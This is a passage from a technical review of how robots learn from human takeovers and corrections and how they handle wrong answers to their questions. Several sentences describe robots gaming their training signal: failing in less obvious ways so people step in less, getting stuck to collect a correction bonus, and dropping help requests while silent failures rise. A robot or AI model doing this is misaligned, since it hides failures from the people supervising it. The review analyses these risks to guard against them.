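| Putting a nut on a peg (simulated) | 0.058 | 0.20 | 0.27 |

Ensemble disagreement clearly led to the most human input. This fits the fact that Menda and colleagues assumed a single way of acting, whereas the demonstrations in all three tasks showed two.

The advantage over human-gated help is less certain on the physical robot. With 40 trials, the difference between 0.05 and 0.06 is too small to rely on. The success rates are also imprecise, since 34 successes in 40 cup trials after retraining are consistent with a true rate of about 71% to 93%.

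The comparison also depends on counting a question as one time step. Suppose an attempt lasts 200 steps and the robot asks one question in half of its attempts. At one step per question, the questions add 0.0025 to the rate. If each question took as much of the user's time as 20 steps of steering, they would add 0.05, and UPS would need slightly more human input on the cup task than human-gated help, not counting the time the user spends watching the robot.

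A robot's success and intervention rates can both improve while the total penalty for its failures and takeovers rises. Before retraining, the robot failed silently three times in the 40 cup trials and requested seven takeovers, one of them unnecessary. With a penalty of 50 per failure and 10 per takeover, and excluding clarifying questions, the total was 3 × 50 + 7 × 10 = 220. After retraining, the robot succeeded more often and requested no takeovers, but its six silent failures brought the total to 300. The increase in silent failures may be due to chance, since they fell from six to four in simulation.

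Retraining also creates work that the intervention rates don't include. Yuan and colleagues recalibrate after each update. Their calibration set has 80 cases, twice as many as the test, and a person had to mark the acceptable outcomes at every phase of each case.

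## Updating the robot from human corrections

When a person takes over from the robot, they rescue the current attempt and leave a recording the robot can learn from. The recording shows what the robot was doing beforehand, when the person stepped in and what they did instead. Learning methods differ in which of these they rely on. Suppose a robot arm is nudging a mug towards the edge of a table. The person takes over, backs the gripper away and grasps the mug from the other side on the third try. The robot could learn to repeat the person's movements, including the failed tries, or it could learn only that nudging the mug was a mistake. It could also treat the new grasp as a suggestion and keep it if it works.

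### Copying the person's actions

DAgger and its human-gated version, HG-DAgger, add the person's actions to the training data and retrain the policy to reproduce them. They need no measure of success, but they treat every recorded movement as correct, so the policy has no way to become better than the person, who is probably clumsier with a hand controller than with their own hands.

Sagheb and Losey (2025) try to recover what the person meant to do in *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*. They treat each recorded action as a = a* + ε, where a* is the intended action and ε is the person's error. During training, the software may replace a recorded action with any other within a distance Δ, and it favors replacements that let the policy choose one action with confidence in each situation. If three people move the gripper 8, 10 and 12 mm at the same point, a Δ of 2 mm lets the software treat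 10 mm as the intended movement in all three cases.

In tests with data from 20 people, including teaching a robot arm to play air hockey, this worked better than existing methods that also learn only from recordings. A larger Δ removes more noise but lets the policy drift further from what people showed. The method can't correct an error that everyone makes in the same direction, and it assumes that all the teachers want the same thing.

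### Learning from the takeover itself

Noticing a mistake is often easier than correcting it well. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a safety driver who brakes hard just before a collision. A car that copies the driver learns to brake late instead of learning to avoid the situation.

RLIF uses *reinforcement learning*, which trains a policy by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is −1 for the robot's last step before a takeover and 0 for every other step. The learning algorithm also penalizes the actions that led to the takeover, with smaller penalties for earlier actions. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, an action that always leads to a takeover 20 steps later receives a penalty of about 0.82.

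The person's own movements can be poor, as long as they are more likely to step in after a bad action than after a good one. Luo and colleagues tested this with simulated experts whose judgment was separate from their skill. An expert usually stepped in if it judged its own action better than the robot's by a set margin, and rarely otherwise. These are the scores for turning a pen in a simulated robot hand, where 100 is a very good expert:

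| Expert's own score | RLIF, takeovers based on judgment | RLIF, takeovers at random | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 90 | 88 | 43 | 73 |
| About 40 | 81 | 34 | 60 |
| About 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |

RLIF far outperformed its weakest teacher, but only when the takeovers were well timed. Its results got worse when the researchers made the expert's judgment less accurate. On a physical arm supervised by a person, RLIF learned in 20 minutes to insert a tightly fitting peg every time, and it learned to unfold a cloth with 95% success.

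Luo and colleagues also derive limits on how far each method can fall short of the best possible policy. The limit for DAgger depends on how well the expert acts. The limit for RLIF depends on either the expert's actions or a policy that follows the expert's judgment, whichever would score higher. Suppose the best possible score is 100, the expert's actions would score 40, and a policy that follows the expert's judgment would score 90. If the remaining error term is 5 for both methods, DAgger can fall short by up to 65 and RLIF by up to 15. Luo and colleagues conclude that RLIF is at least as good as DAgger, but a smaller maximum shortfall doesn't guarantee a smaller shortfall in practice.

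RLIF penalizes the robot only when a person takes over, so failures that nobody notices go unpenalized. This is worrying for a robot that people rely on. If the person often overlooks a cup in the wrong bin, training does little to stop the robot from putting it there. The robot could also learn to reduce takeovers by failing in less obvious ways.

Attributing the failure to the last step before a takeover is also only roughly right, because people need time to react. *OopsieRecover* (2026) instead treats a window of several steps before the takeover as evidence of the failing behaviour, and the person's actions as the preferred continuation, which again assumes that those actions were good.

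### Letting the outcome judge the correction

In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) keep the person's actions but use the outcome of the task to decide how closely to follow them. Their system, HIL-SERL, gets its reward from a classifier that detects from camera images whether the task is complete. Recording examples for the classifier takes about five minutes, and its accuracy is generally above 95%.

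The software learns a value Q(s, a), the discounted reward it expects after taking action a in situation s. It repeatedly moves this estimate towards the target

r + γQ(s′, a′)

where r is the immediate reward, γ is the discount, s′ is the next situation and a′ is the action the policy would choose there. If success pays 1 and γ is 0.99, an action ten steps before success is worth about 0.90, and one 100 steps before it about 0.37. The policy shifts towards actions with higher values. A clumsy correction that eventually leads to success earns some credit, but a quicker movement that the robot finds later earns more.

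HIL-SERL stores the person's actions in two memories, one for demonstrations and corrections and one for everything that happens during training. It draws half of each training batch from each memory. If the first holds 5,000 steps and the second 45,000, a corrected step is drawn ten times as often as one of the robot's own. Corrections therefore strongly influence early training, but the robot does not have to copy them.

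Luo and colleagues trained robots on tasks such as inserting a memory card into a motherboard and using two arms to fit a car dashboard. The robots succeeded in every test trial, usually after one to two and a half hours of training. HG-DAgger, given the same number of training episodes and a similar number of corrections, succeeded in 29% of trials with the memory card and 41% with the dashboard.

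The researchers measured the effect of corrections by removing them and supplying 200 demonstrations instead of the usual 20 to 30. Success fell to 48% on the memory card task and 0% on the dashboard task. It stayed at 100% for flipping an object in a pan, which happens too fast for a person to correct easily. Corrections seem to matter most in slow, precise work where the robot would rarely succeed by chance.

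The results still depend on how the person corrects the robot. Luo and colleagues found that the policy improved faster when the operator made specific corrections and otherwise let the robot explore. They warn against repeatedly taking over for long periods and finishing the task, because this makes the value estimates too high and training unstable. A trained operator can follow that advice, but an owner who wants the dishes put away will probably take over and finish the task.

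### RECAP

π*0.6 (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), from the company Physical Intelligence, applies reinforcement learning to a full VLA. Its method, RECAP, combines demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and human corrections.

A person first records whether each attempt succeeded. Every step then gets a reward of −1, and a failed attempt ends with a large extra penalty. A second network looks at the camera images and the instruction and predicts the total reward still to come, V. If the robot is on course to succeed, V is roughly minus the number of steps left. The *advantage* of an action measures whether things went better than V predicted:

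A = rewards over the next N steps + V after N steps − V now

After the initial training, N is 50 steps, or one second of movement. Suppose V is −300 when the robot picks up a shirt and −230 a second later. The advantage is −50 − 230 + 300 = 20, so the robot is 20 steps ahead of the prediction. If the shirt slips and V becomes −320 instead, the advantage is −50 − 320 + 300 = −70. In practice, the software rescales these values by the length of the task.

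The software labels an action "positive" if its advantage exceeds a threshold for that task and "negative" if it doesn't. The threshold is usually set so that about 40% of the data from the robot's latest attempts count as positive. The policy then trains on all the data, with the label as an extra input. When the robot is in use, the policy always receives the label "positive", so it produces the kind of action that had that label in training.

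This avoids the need to calculate the probability the policy assigned to an action, which standard reinforcement learning often requires and which is hard to do for policies that generate movements from noise. On T-shirts and shorts, RECAP achieved much higher throughput (successful tasks per hour) than two standard alternatives trained on the same data.

Amin and colleagues tested RECAP on long tasks with two-armed robots:

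| Task | Robot's own attempts | Attempts with corrections | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 300 in each of two rounds | None | Throughput up by about 50% |
| Folding varied laundry | 450 | 287 | Throughput more than doubled |
| Making a double espresso | 414 | 429 | Throughput more than doubled |
| Assembling boxes | 600 in each of two rounds | 360 in each round | Throughput doubled |

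The failure rate also fell by about half on varied laundry and espresso. Final success rates were above 90% on every task except varied laundry. One robot made espresso for 13 hours, and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. Throughput on boxes fell after the first round of training before rising, so a single round can make a robot worse for a while.

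The experiments don't show how much the corrections contributed. The T-shirt task shows that a robot can improve from practice alone, but its success rate was already close to the maximum, so it could mostly improve only in speed. On the other three tasks, the robot was trained on both corrections and practice, and nobody trained a version without the corrections.

One further test might have separated the effect of practice from that of human corrections. The robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, from a starting position where the earlier policy often got this wrong, and it succeeded 97% of the time. The main text says that the robot learned this without any intervention data, but the appendix lists 280 and 378 correction episodes for the same test. Until the researchers resolve that contradiction, the result is not evidence that practice alone removed the mistake.

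RECAP also makes an exception for corrections, which it labels "positive" whatever their advantage. Amin and colleagues say this is reasonable if experts always correct well. Yet they write that even experts can't guarantee consistent quality, and that corrections mainly fix large mistakes and show the robot solutions it wouldn't find alone. If a person fumbles a shirt during a correction, RECAP still trains the policy to treat the fumble as a good action, even though the value network could have labeled many such moments negative.

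### Correcting only where the robot needs it

Retraining a whole policy is a drastic fix for a robot that does nearly everything right but misses a slot by a few millimetres. *Residual learning* instead freezes the original policy and trains a second network to add corrections to that policy's actions. Yuan and colleagues' cup-sorting robot learns this way.

A residual only works if the original policy is already nearly right. A small residual can straighten a cup, but it won't redirect a reach from the left bin to the right one. In the HIL-SERL experiments, a residual method built on a copied policy scored 97% at flipping objects but 0% on both the memory card and dashboard tasks, where copying had worked poorly.

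Singh, Caniot and colleagues (2026), in *When, Where, and What to Correct*, use corrections to decide when the residual should act and in which directions. The person adds an adjustment to the robot's movement, without replacing it. The robot's action is then

a = a_base + g × r

where r is the residual and g is a gate, 1 when the residual is active and 0 when it isn't. The researchers collected only 8 to 10 runs with corrections for each task.

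The first gate learned from moments when the person was correcting the robot, and it never opened in 10 runs in which the robot worked alone. This was probably because the person's adjustments had already changed the situation, so the gate had learned to recognise the effects of help. A second gate learned from the five steps before each correction, when the robot was still in control, and it opened in all 10 runs.

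This is useful evidence for anyone training a robot to recognise when it needs help, but opening at some point in a run is an easy test for a gate to pass. On the task of inserting a marker into a groove, the second gate had an AUROC of 0.85, so it usually scored risky moments higher than safe ones, but it detected only 17 of 36 held-out moments when a person began correcting the robot. When the gate misses such a moment, the robot does what the original policy would have done.

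Singh and colleagues looked for patterns in the corrections to decide where to adjust. The arm has seven joints, but people moved them in coordinated ways. Two directions of joint movement accounted for at least 96% of the squared size of the corrections for the marker and for stacking cups, and three directions accounted for 97% for stacking trays. The robot had to explore only these two or three dimensions instead of seven. Reinforcement learning then found the adjustment from the robot's own successes and failures, without copying the person's corrections.

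| Task | Original policy | Copying the corrections | Learning from reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking trays | 7 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Inserting a marker | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| Stacking cups | 2 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 8 of 12 |

Average success rose from 33.3% to 75.0%, whereas copying the corrections left it at about 31% and made tray stacking worse. With 12 trials for each task and condition, the gain on the marker task alone could be luck, but the overall increase from 12 successes to 27 is very unlikely to be.

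The comparison with copying is less clear-cut because the copying version could move all seven joints freely and didn't get the two rounds of practice the other version had. Singh and colleagues trained another copying version with the same restricted directions and found its typical adjustment was 3.7 times as large, but they give no success rates for it. The gate also learned from particular operators, and someone who steps in earlier or later would produce a different gate.

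### What real corrections look like

Researchers often develop these methods with simulated helpers, because real ones are slow and expensive. To find out how real people behave, *Q-OIL* had eight people supervise a simulated robot arm on three tasks, which produced 24 training runs and about 200,000 recorded steps. It then trained a very good policy for each task and used that policy's value estimates to judge the actions of the people and the robot.

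People usually took over after the robot's progress had stalled or gone backwards, although its actions just before a takeover were hardly worse than at other times. A model based on stalled progress caught 61% of the moments when people intervened, compared with 45% for a model based on single bad actions. But only 17.5% of the interventions that the stalled-progress model predicted took place.

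This undermines the idea that a takeover identifies one bad action. RLIF can still assign some blame to earlier steps through its discount factor, but the steps responsible may come well before the last step before the takeover. The longer windows in Singh and colleagues' gate and in OopsieRecover fit the data better.

The corrections were poor. Each action was scored by dividing the estimated number of steps to the goal after it by the number after the best available action, so higher is worse. Corrections averaged 3.16 and demonstrations 1.91. The ratio exaggerates small errors near the goal, where an action that leaves six steps instead of two scores 3. Corrections also start from awkward positions that demonstrators rarely reach. Even so, 30.1% of takeovers left the robot further from its goal than it was when the takeover began.

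People also tended to use a different strategy from the one the robot eventually learned. For example, someone might grasp an object from the left when the robot was learning to grasp it from the right. Both strategies can work, but a policy that copies the person while practising its own approach may end up switching between them, so even a good correction can be unhelpful.

All eight participants were familiar with controlling robots remotely, so the general public might do worse. They used a hand controller that moved a simulated arm in only four ways, and they had two camera views. Physical Intelligence's trained operators, working with real arms, may do much better. But if their corrections resembled the participants', RECAP would label many takeovers as positive even though they set the task back.

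### Two value estimates and a fading bonus

Q-OIL adds a small bonus to the reward for every step the person controls, to encourage the robot to explore nearby actions. With a single value estimate, the bonus would also reach the robot's actions just before the takeover, because the update rule passes reward back to earlier steps. The robot would then learn to get stuck so that the person takes over.

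Suppose success pays 1, the bonus is 0.1 per step, the discount is 0.99 and a takeover lasts ten steps. The bonuses could add up to 0.95 to the value of the action that caused the takeover, almost as much as success itself. Q-OIL therefore keeps two estimates:

- Task estimate: Q_task moves towards r + γQ_task(s′, a′)
- Optimistic estimate: Q_opt moves towards r + bonus + γQ_task(s′, a′)

The policy chooses actions using the optimistic estimate, but both estimates use only the task estimate to value future steps. A corrected action receives a bonus of 0.1, and the mistake before it receives none. In tests with a simulated helper, success stayed stable for bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5. With a single estimate, success collapsed when the bonus was large.

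The bonus should fade as the robot improves, because training samples past steps at random and corrected steps make up a shrinking share of them. But the fading can be slow. If people control 20% of the first 5,000 steps and none of the next 5,000, corrected steps still make up 10% of the memory at the end. Some bias may also remain, although the paper argues that the bonus eventually introduces none. An action that appears in memory only as a correction keeps its full bonus, however rarely training samples it. Q-OIL also includes a mild pull towards copying corrections, with a fixed weight.

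Four people then supervised six learning methods on two simulated tasks, for 48 runs in total. Q-OIL learned fastest, while HIL-SERL and RLIF failed to learn within the 8,000 or 12,000 steps allowed. HIL-SERL's perfect scores came after longer training with different operators, so these failures suggest that the scores depend on enough time and perhaps skilled help. In further tests with simulated helpers, copying was competitive when the helper was perfect, and Q-OIL's lead was largest when the helper was weakest.

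On three tasks with a physical arm, *Q-OIL* reports success rates 10% to 50% higher than the alternatives, with almost 30% less human effort. The researchers also used it to train a residual for a frozen VLA that controlled two arms:

| Task | Method | Full task completed | Training steps under human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a bottle in a backpack's side pocket | Q-OIL | 50% of 30 trials | 18.1% |
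| | Same method without the bonus | 0% of 30 trials | 25.2% |
| Pouring coffee beans from a test tube | Q-OIL | 70% of 10 trials | 10.7% |
| | Same method without the bonus | 30% of 10 trials | 23.8% |

The difference on the backpack is far too large to be chance variation between trials, but it could still reflect a lucky training run. The coffee result rests on seven successes against three. One person supervised the three single-arm tasks, so those results provide little evidence of how well the method works with different helpers. The bonus also rewards whatever the helper does, so a consistently bad helper would lead the robot to explore in the wrong places until the task reward outweighed the bonus.

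### Keeping old skills

A network that learns a new task can lose an old one, because training changes the same weights that produced the earlier behaviour. Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*. Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026) measured it on physical robots in *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* They taught a VLA five one-armed tasks in sequence and, separately, five two-armed tasks, including folding clothes. They scored performance from 0 to 100, with credit for partly finished tasks.

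| Training method | Average score, one arm | Average score, two arms |
|---|---|---|
| Each new task's data only | 31.4 | 38.3 |
| All tasks at once, same computing budget | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| New data mixed with some old data | 97.2 | 97.2 |

After training on each new task alone, the one-armed robot scored 0 on its second task and 85 on its last. Mixing in old recordings, known as *replay*, almost eliminated this forgetting. Keeping 2% of the old recordings worked nearly as well as keeping 20%, provided the robot revisited them often enough. When only 5% of training batches came from old data, scores on earlier tasks fell by an average of 21 points.

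*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) has a more optimistic title, but its simulation results are largely similar. With 2% of the old data, large pretrained models lost 10 to 20 percentage points on earlier tasks, compared with 40 to 50 for smaller networks trained from scratch. Without any old data, the large models lost about 70 points on one group of tasks. A little more training restored the lost skills, so the models had kept some of the underlying knowledge. However, an owner may not notice that a robot needs this training until after it has made a mistake, such as dropping a glass.

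Zhu and colleagues argue that simulated benchmarks underestimate forgetting because the tasks resemble one another, the models may have seen them in earlier training, and researchers often scale the robot's movements using statistics from tasks it hasn't trained on yet. Both experiments also used hundreds of complete demonstrations, whereas real corrections are short fragments from difficult moments. A robot that trains only on corrections could forget the easy parts of the same task.

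A robot can make its own recordings of old tasks if nobody kept the originals. *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation* (2026) has the robot record itself performing tasks it already knows, then mixes those recordings with new human demonstrations. In a simulated test on a different robot body, this raised performance on old tasks from 21.4% to 36.0%, which is still poor. The robot also can't record skills it has already lost.

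Reinforcement learning may cause less forgetting, because the robot learns from actions that its current policy already tends to produce. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) found little forgetting when VLAs learned a series of tasks this way, and much more when they learned by copying demonstrations instead. But *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) found severe forgetting with reinforcement learning in vision-language models, which answer questions about images and don't control robots. A common safeguard that limits how much training can change the model's behaviour didn't prevent the forgetting and made new tasks harder to learn. The results may differ because of how similar the successive tasks were, so an engineer shouldn't rely on reinforcement learning alone to protect old skills.

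The correction methods have different safeguards:

| Method | What protects old skills | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| DAgger and HG-DAgger | Retraining on all earlier data as well as new corrections | Skills with no stored data can fade |
| RLIF and HIL-SERL | A memory of earlier steps on the same task | The memory doesn't cover other tasks |
| RECAP | Each round restarts from the pretrained model and uses all the data for the task | Fine-tuning for one task can weaken others |
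| Singh and colleagues' residual | A frozen policy and a gate that is usually closed | The gate can open when the robot needs no adjustment |
| Q-OIL's version for VLAs | A frozen policy and a small residual | The residual can disturb movements that were already right |

Freezing the policy gives the strongest protection, because engineers can restore the robot's original behavior by switching off the residual. While the robot practiced, Singh and colleagues' gate was open for only 8.5% of time steps on the marker task and 21.3% on the cup task.

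Tests of forgetting usually measure whether the robot can still do its old tasks, not whether it still asks for help when it should. Yuan and colleagues' robot kept its original policy frozen, yet after learning from corrections it stopped requesting takeovers on the cup task, even though its silent failures rose. An engineer could check for this by saving cases in which the robot correctly asked for help and rerunning them after every update.

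## Handling wrong answers to the robot's questions

A robot that asks for help at the right moment will still fail if it acts on a wrong answer. Suppose a kitchen robot is about to set a plastic tray on the stove and asks whether the burner is on. The person says "off", but the burner is on. The robot gets the same answer whether the person looked at the wrong burner or didn't look at all, but the two mistakes have different remedies.

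| Kind of wrong answer | Example | What can help |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken | The person misreads the knob | A sensor or a second person |
| Guessed | The person can't see the stove but answers anyway | An "I don't know" button |
| Misunderstood | The person thinks the robot means the front burner | A clearer question |
| Stale | Someone turned the burner on after the answer | Asking just before acting |
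| Missing | Nobody replies | A time limit and a safe default |
| Inconsistent between people | Two people want the tray in different places | A record of who said what |
| Deliberately false | A child says "off" as a joke | Limits on what one answer can permit |

Guesses are hard to spot because some of them are right. If a person knows the answer 80% of the time and otherwise guesses between two options, 90% of their answers will be right. With an "I don't know" button, the same person might answer only 80% of the questions, but the robot could trust those answers and look elsewhere for the rest.

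Robots lose time when people don't answer them. In *Symbiotic-Autonomous Service Robots for User-Requested Tasks in a Multi-Floor Building*, Veloso, Biswas and colleagues describe CoBot-2, a wheeled robot without arms that ran errands in an office building and asked people to press the lift buttons. Over two weeks it completed 140 tasks in 9 hours and 13 minutes, and spent about a quarter of that time waiting for people to help. After five minutes without help, it emailed the researchers. But if nobody pressed "Done" at the end of a task, CoBot-2 marked the task as complete and moved on. Treating silence as confirmation does little harm when the task is to deliver a spoken message, but it would be a bad rule for delivering medicine.

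### How the question affects the answer

In *How robots' questions affect the accuracy of the human responses*, Rosenthal, Dey and Veloso (2009) studied whether the way a robot asks a question affects how accurately people answer. In follow-up experiments, a toy robot asked about the shapes of building blocks and a mobile robot asked where it was. The researchers varied whether the robot described its surroundings, gave its best guess, admitted uncertainty or explained what its sensors had picked up. The same combination worked best in both experiments, and it did better than the one specialists had predicted would be best. According to *Ask The Right Question* (2012), a blog post about these experiments, people answered more carefully when the robot expressed uncertainty.

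A robot that asks "Is it on?" leaves the person to work out what "it" is. "I think the back left burner is on, but steam is blocking my camera. Is it on?" is clearer, but it also reveals which answer the robot expects, which might sway the person. Mississippi State University's *Robot inquisition keeps witnesses on the right track* describes an experiment in which 100 people watched a slide show of a theft and then answered questions about it, some of which mentioned objects that had not been there. When a human interviewer asked these misleading questions, the accuracy of people's recall fell by 40%. The article presents a robot interviewer as a way around the problem, so a robot's suggestions may sway people less than a person's do. The experiment also tested people's memory of a theft, whereas the robot is asking about a burner the person can see.

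The options a question offers can also affect how accurately people answer. In *How are your robot friends doing?*, a 2020 study of remote control, people reported what the other robots in a team were doing. They were right 54% of the time with a text questionnaire, but only 21% of the time when it listed some of the possible states and left out others. Guessing would have scored 33%. Conformal prediction also shortens the list of options, so although the study was small and tested memory, its result is a good reason to include "none of these" in every question.

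Bystanders may not understand what a robot wants. In *Encouraging Bystander Assistance for Urban Robots* (2024), robots asked for help 216 times, in three different styles, and people helped in most cases. Two people declined to push a stuck robot because of the effort. The other failures came from people who didn't fully understand the request. Playful requests made people the most willing to help, but people misunderstood some of them.

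### Attention and repeated questions

People pay less attention to a machine that is usually right. In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), 42 students searched images of circuit boards for defects. Half worked alone, and half checked boards on which a robot had apparently already marked the defects. The marks were correct for the first three-quarters of the session, and then the robot missed five defects. Students working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five, while those working after the robot found 3.3.

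Both groups uncovered almost the whole surface of each board, and the people checking the robot's work searched for about as long as the other group. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the people checking the robot's work looked at the boards but took in less. If so, a robot can't reliably detect an inattentive helper from how quickly they answer.

A visible failure makes people more careful, though perhaps not for long. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people supervising software agents caught hidden defects more often right after an obvious failure, but a single correct result between the failure and the defect weakened the effect. Staying alert for rare events is also hard work, as the *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) notes, and attention declines over long periods.

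A robot that asks too often wastes some of people's limited attention. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026), 20 people supervised a four-legged robot exploring outdoors while also checking its labels on photographs. Each person did three 10-minute sessions. In one, the robot called for help whenever it had barely moved or had explored nothing new for about ten seconds. In another, a neural network determined when it called. The network had been trained on simulated missions to predict how well the robot would do alone and how much a person's help would add.

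| | No calls | Simple rule | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls per session | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Calls that led to useful help | – | 47% | 63% |
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Reported workload (0–100) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The usefulness figures are slightly biased toward the network, because a call counted as useful only if the robot made progress before the next call, and less frequent calls leave more time for that. The area explored doesn't depend on this definition, and it was clearly larger with the network. Most participants were novices, so experienced operators might benefit less.

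Larger studies of repeated alerts come from medicine. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, analysed more than a million reminders shown to 112 clinicians. With each extra reminder per patient visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder, which would lower an acceptance rate of 20% to 14%. Acceptance was also 10% lower for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient.

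The number of patients a clinician saw made no measurable difference, and acceptance of six new reminders did not decline steadily over time. "Fatigue" may therefore be a misleading name for how people respond to too many uninformative alerts. These are correlations, and clinicians with more complicated patients may have had other reasons to dismiss reminders. The 2026 review *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a similar pattern among nurses, but that evidence is partly self-reported.

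A robot can repeat fewer questions by remembering the answers, but those answers become outdated. It needs a different expiry time for each kind of fact, perhaps a minute for whether a burner is on and several months for where the cups go.

### What wrong answers do to a guarantee

Ren and colleagues' guarantee of task success assumes that people answer correctly. To drop that assumption, let ε be the share of tasks in which the prediction set leaves out the right option. Let h be the share of tasks in which the robot asks a question, and w the share of those in which the person answers wrongly. In the worst case, the two kinds of failure never fall in the same task, so

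success rate ≥ 1 − ε − h × w.

If coverage is 90%, the robot asks questions in 40% of tasks, and 10% of the answers are wrong, the guarantee is 1 − 0.10 − 0.40 × 0.10 = 86%. Raising coverage to 95% would not recover the lost four points if the robot then asked in 90% of tasks. The guarantee would still be 1 − 0.05 − 0.90 × 0.10 = 86%, and the person would have to answer more than twice as many questions. If the extra questions also made the person careless and 15% of the answers were wrong, the guarantee would fall to 81.5%.

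Ren and colleagues' kitchen robot asked for help in 67% of trials. If people had answered wrongly in 10% of those trials, its rate of correct plans could have dropped from 87% to about 80%, below the 85% target.

Errors also accumulate over a long task. If a robot asks five questions and each answer has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one wrong answer is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. Keeping that chance below 10% would require each answer to be right about 98% of the time. Real errors are rarely independent, however. If one misunderstanding spoils all five answers, the errors fall in fewer tasks, and the chance of a task having any could be as low as 5%.

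### Treating an answer as evidence

A robot can use Bayes' rule to combine a person's answer with its earlier estimate. Yuan and colleagues' cup-sorting robot instead treats the answer as certain.

Suppose the robot is 90% sure that a burner is on, and a helper who is right 95% of the time says "off". In 1,000 such situations, the burner would be on in 900, and the helper would wrongly say "off" in 45 of them. It would be off in the other 100, and the helper would correctly say so in 95. Of the 140 "off" answers, 45 would be wrong:

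P(on, given "off") = 45 / (45 + 95) ≈ 32%

That chance is far too high to risk putting down a plastic tray, so the robot should look for more evidence first. (Whether it should ever overrule the person is a separate question.) If the robot had started out 50% sure that the burner was on, the same answer would have left only a 5% chance that it was.

The result is accurate only if the numbers used to calculate it are. If the robot reports 90% confidence but is right only 70% of the time when it does, the chance that it is right after the person disagrees is 11%, not 32%. The rule also assumes that the robot's and the person's mistakes are independent. If the robot has told the person what it expects, an answer that agrees may partly repeat the robot's own guess and should count for less.

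Sometimes the robot can check an answer after acting on it. If someone in the lift wrongly told CoBot-2 that it had reached its floor, the robot got out, read a marker that identified the floor, detected the mistake and asked for help to get back in. This works well when a wrong answer only delays the robot by a few minutes, but not when acting on it causes damage, such as a melted tray.

### Learning how reliable each helper is

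The calculation above needs the helper's accuracy, which a robot seldom knows in advance. *Learning Accuracy and Availability of Humans Who Help Mobile Robots* (Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey, 2011) presents a method for estimating that accuracy during use. It builds on the *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), a standard method for planning when a robot is unsure of its situation. The robot keeps a probability for each place it might be and chooses actions with a high expected reward. The new model, HOP-POMDP (for "human observation provider"), treats a person's answer as another uncertain observation.

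Each helper has a known location, such as an office, and three numbers:

- Availability, α, is the chance that the person answers at all.
- Accuracy, η, is the chance that an answer is right, if the person gives one.
- The cost of asking, λ, covers the person's time and the interruption.

The chance of getting a right answer is availability times accuracy, α × η. With an availability of 0.7 and an accuracy of 0.9, the robot gets a right answer 63% of the time, a wrong one 7% of the time and no answer 30% of the time.

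These numbers can change the robot's route. Rosenthal and colleagues used data on when people were in their offices to compute a path through part of their building. The path was longer than the shortest one because it passed more people who were likely to help. The model gives no penalty for a question that nobody answers, on the assumption that the request didn't bother anyone. That assumption seems optimistic for a robot that calls at office doors, and the lack of a penalty makes the robot more likely to try people who rarely respond.

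The robot starts with rough values for people's availability and accuracy, and adjusts them after each question. It recomputes its plan only when a statistical test shows that a value has changed significantly. Adjusting the values is difficult because nobody tells the robot which answers were right. It also may not know whom it asked, since it asks when it is unsure where it is.

The robot assigns credit and blame according to its own beliefs about where it is. For example, it may be 90% sure it is at office A when it is really at office B, and the person there correctly says "this is B". If this happens on the tenth update, the published formula lowers the estimated accuracy of the person in office A by 9%, although that person never spoke. The estimated accuracy of the person who answered correctly rises by at most 1 percentage point.

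Rosenthal and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates may not converge to the true values. They give the example of one person who always answers and another who never does. The robot will attribute some of the silence to the person who always answers, because it can't be certain which of them it asked.

The method was tested in a simulation with five locations and two helpers. The robot gained 10 points for reaching the right destination, lost 10 for reaching the wrong one, and lost 1 for each answer it received from a helper. When the helpers were always accurate, the robot estimated their availability at 67% and 41% after 5,000 runs, close to the true values of 70% and 40%.

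The average reward was less impressive, at 3.0 points per run. A robot that knew the true values from the start earned 5.6, and one that always followed its current best plan, without exploring, earned 4.7. The paper nevertheless concludes that its method earned consistently more than the robot that didn't explore. It argues that this robot does very badly whenever it starts by choosing the less available helper.

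The estimates took 1,000 to 2,000 runs to settle. At one run a day, that would take roughly three to five years, and the person in the office may have left by then.

### Asking again, or asking someone else

Engineers often deal with a noisy sensor by taking several readings. CoBot-2's software for reading the floor number in a lift, for example, used the majority result from the last three images. Asking a person again helps less, because someone who has confused two burners will probably repeat the wrong answer. HOP-POMDP assumes that repeating a question to the same person provides no new information.

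In the burner example, the chance that the burner is on is 32% after one "off". A second "off" from another helper, equally accurate and fully independent, would cut it to 2.4%. If the robot instead asked the first helper again, and a helper who was wrong the first time repeats the mistake 80% of the time, a second "off" would lower the chance only to 28%.

A second answer from the same person can help. In an analysis of survey answers about a distance, *Crowds Are Wise (And One's A Crowd)* found that averaging two guesses from one person cut the error by 2 to 13 km, whereas averaging guesses from two people cut it by about 200 km. Steegen (2014) describes an earlier experiment in which a second guess helped more after a three-week delay.

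A second attempt can also be more useful if people assume their first answer was wrong and look for new evidence. According to Scientific American's *You Know More than You Think*, averaging the two answers then gives about half the benefit of asking a second person. A robot might therefore say "please check the knob" instead of repeating its question. But these studies averaged numbers, and answers like "left bin" and "right bin" can't be averaged.

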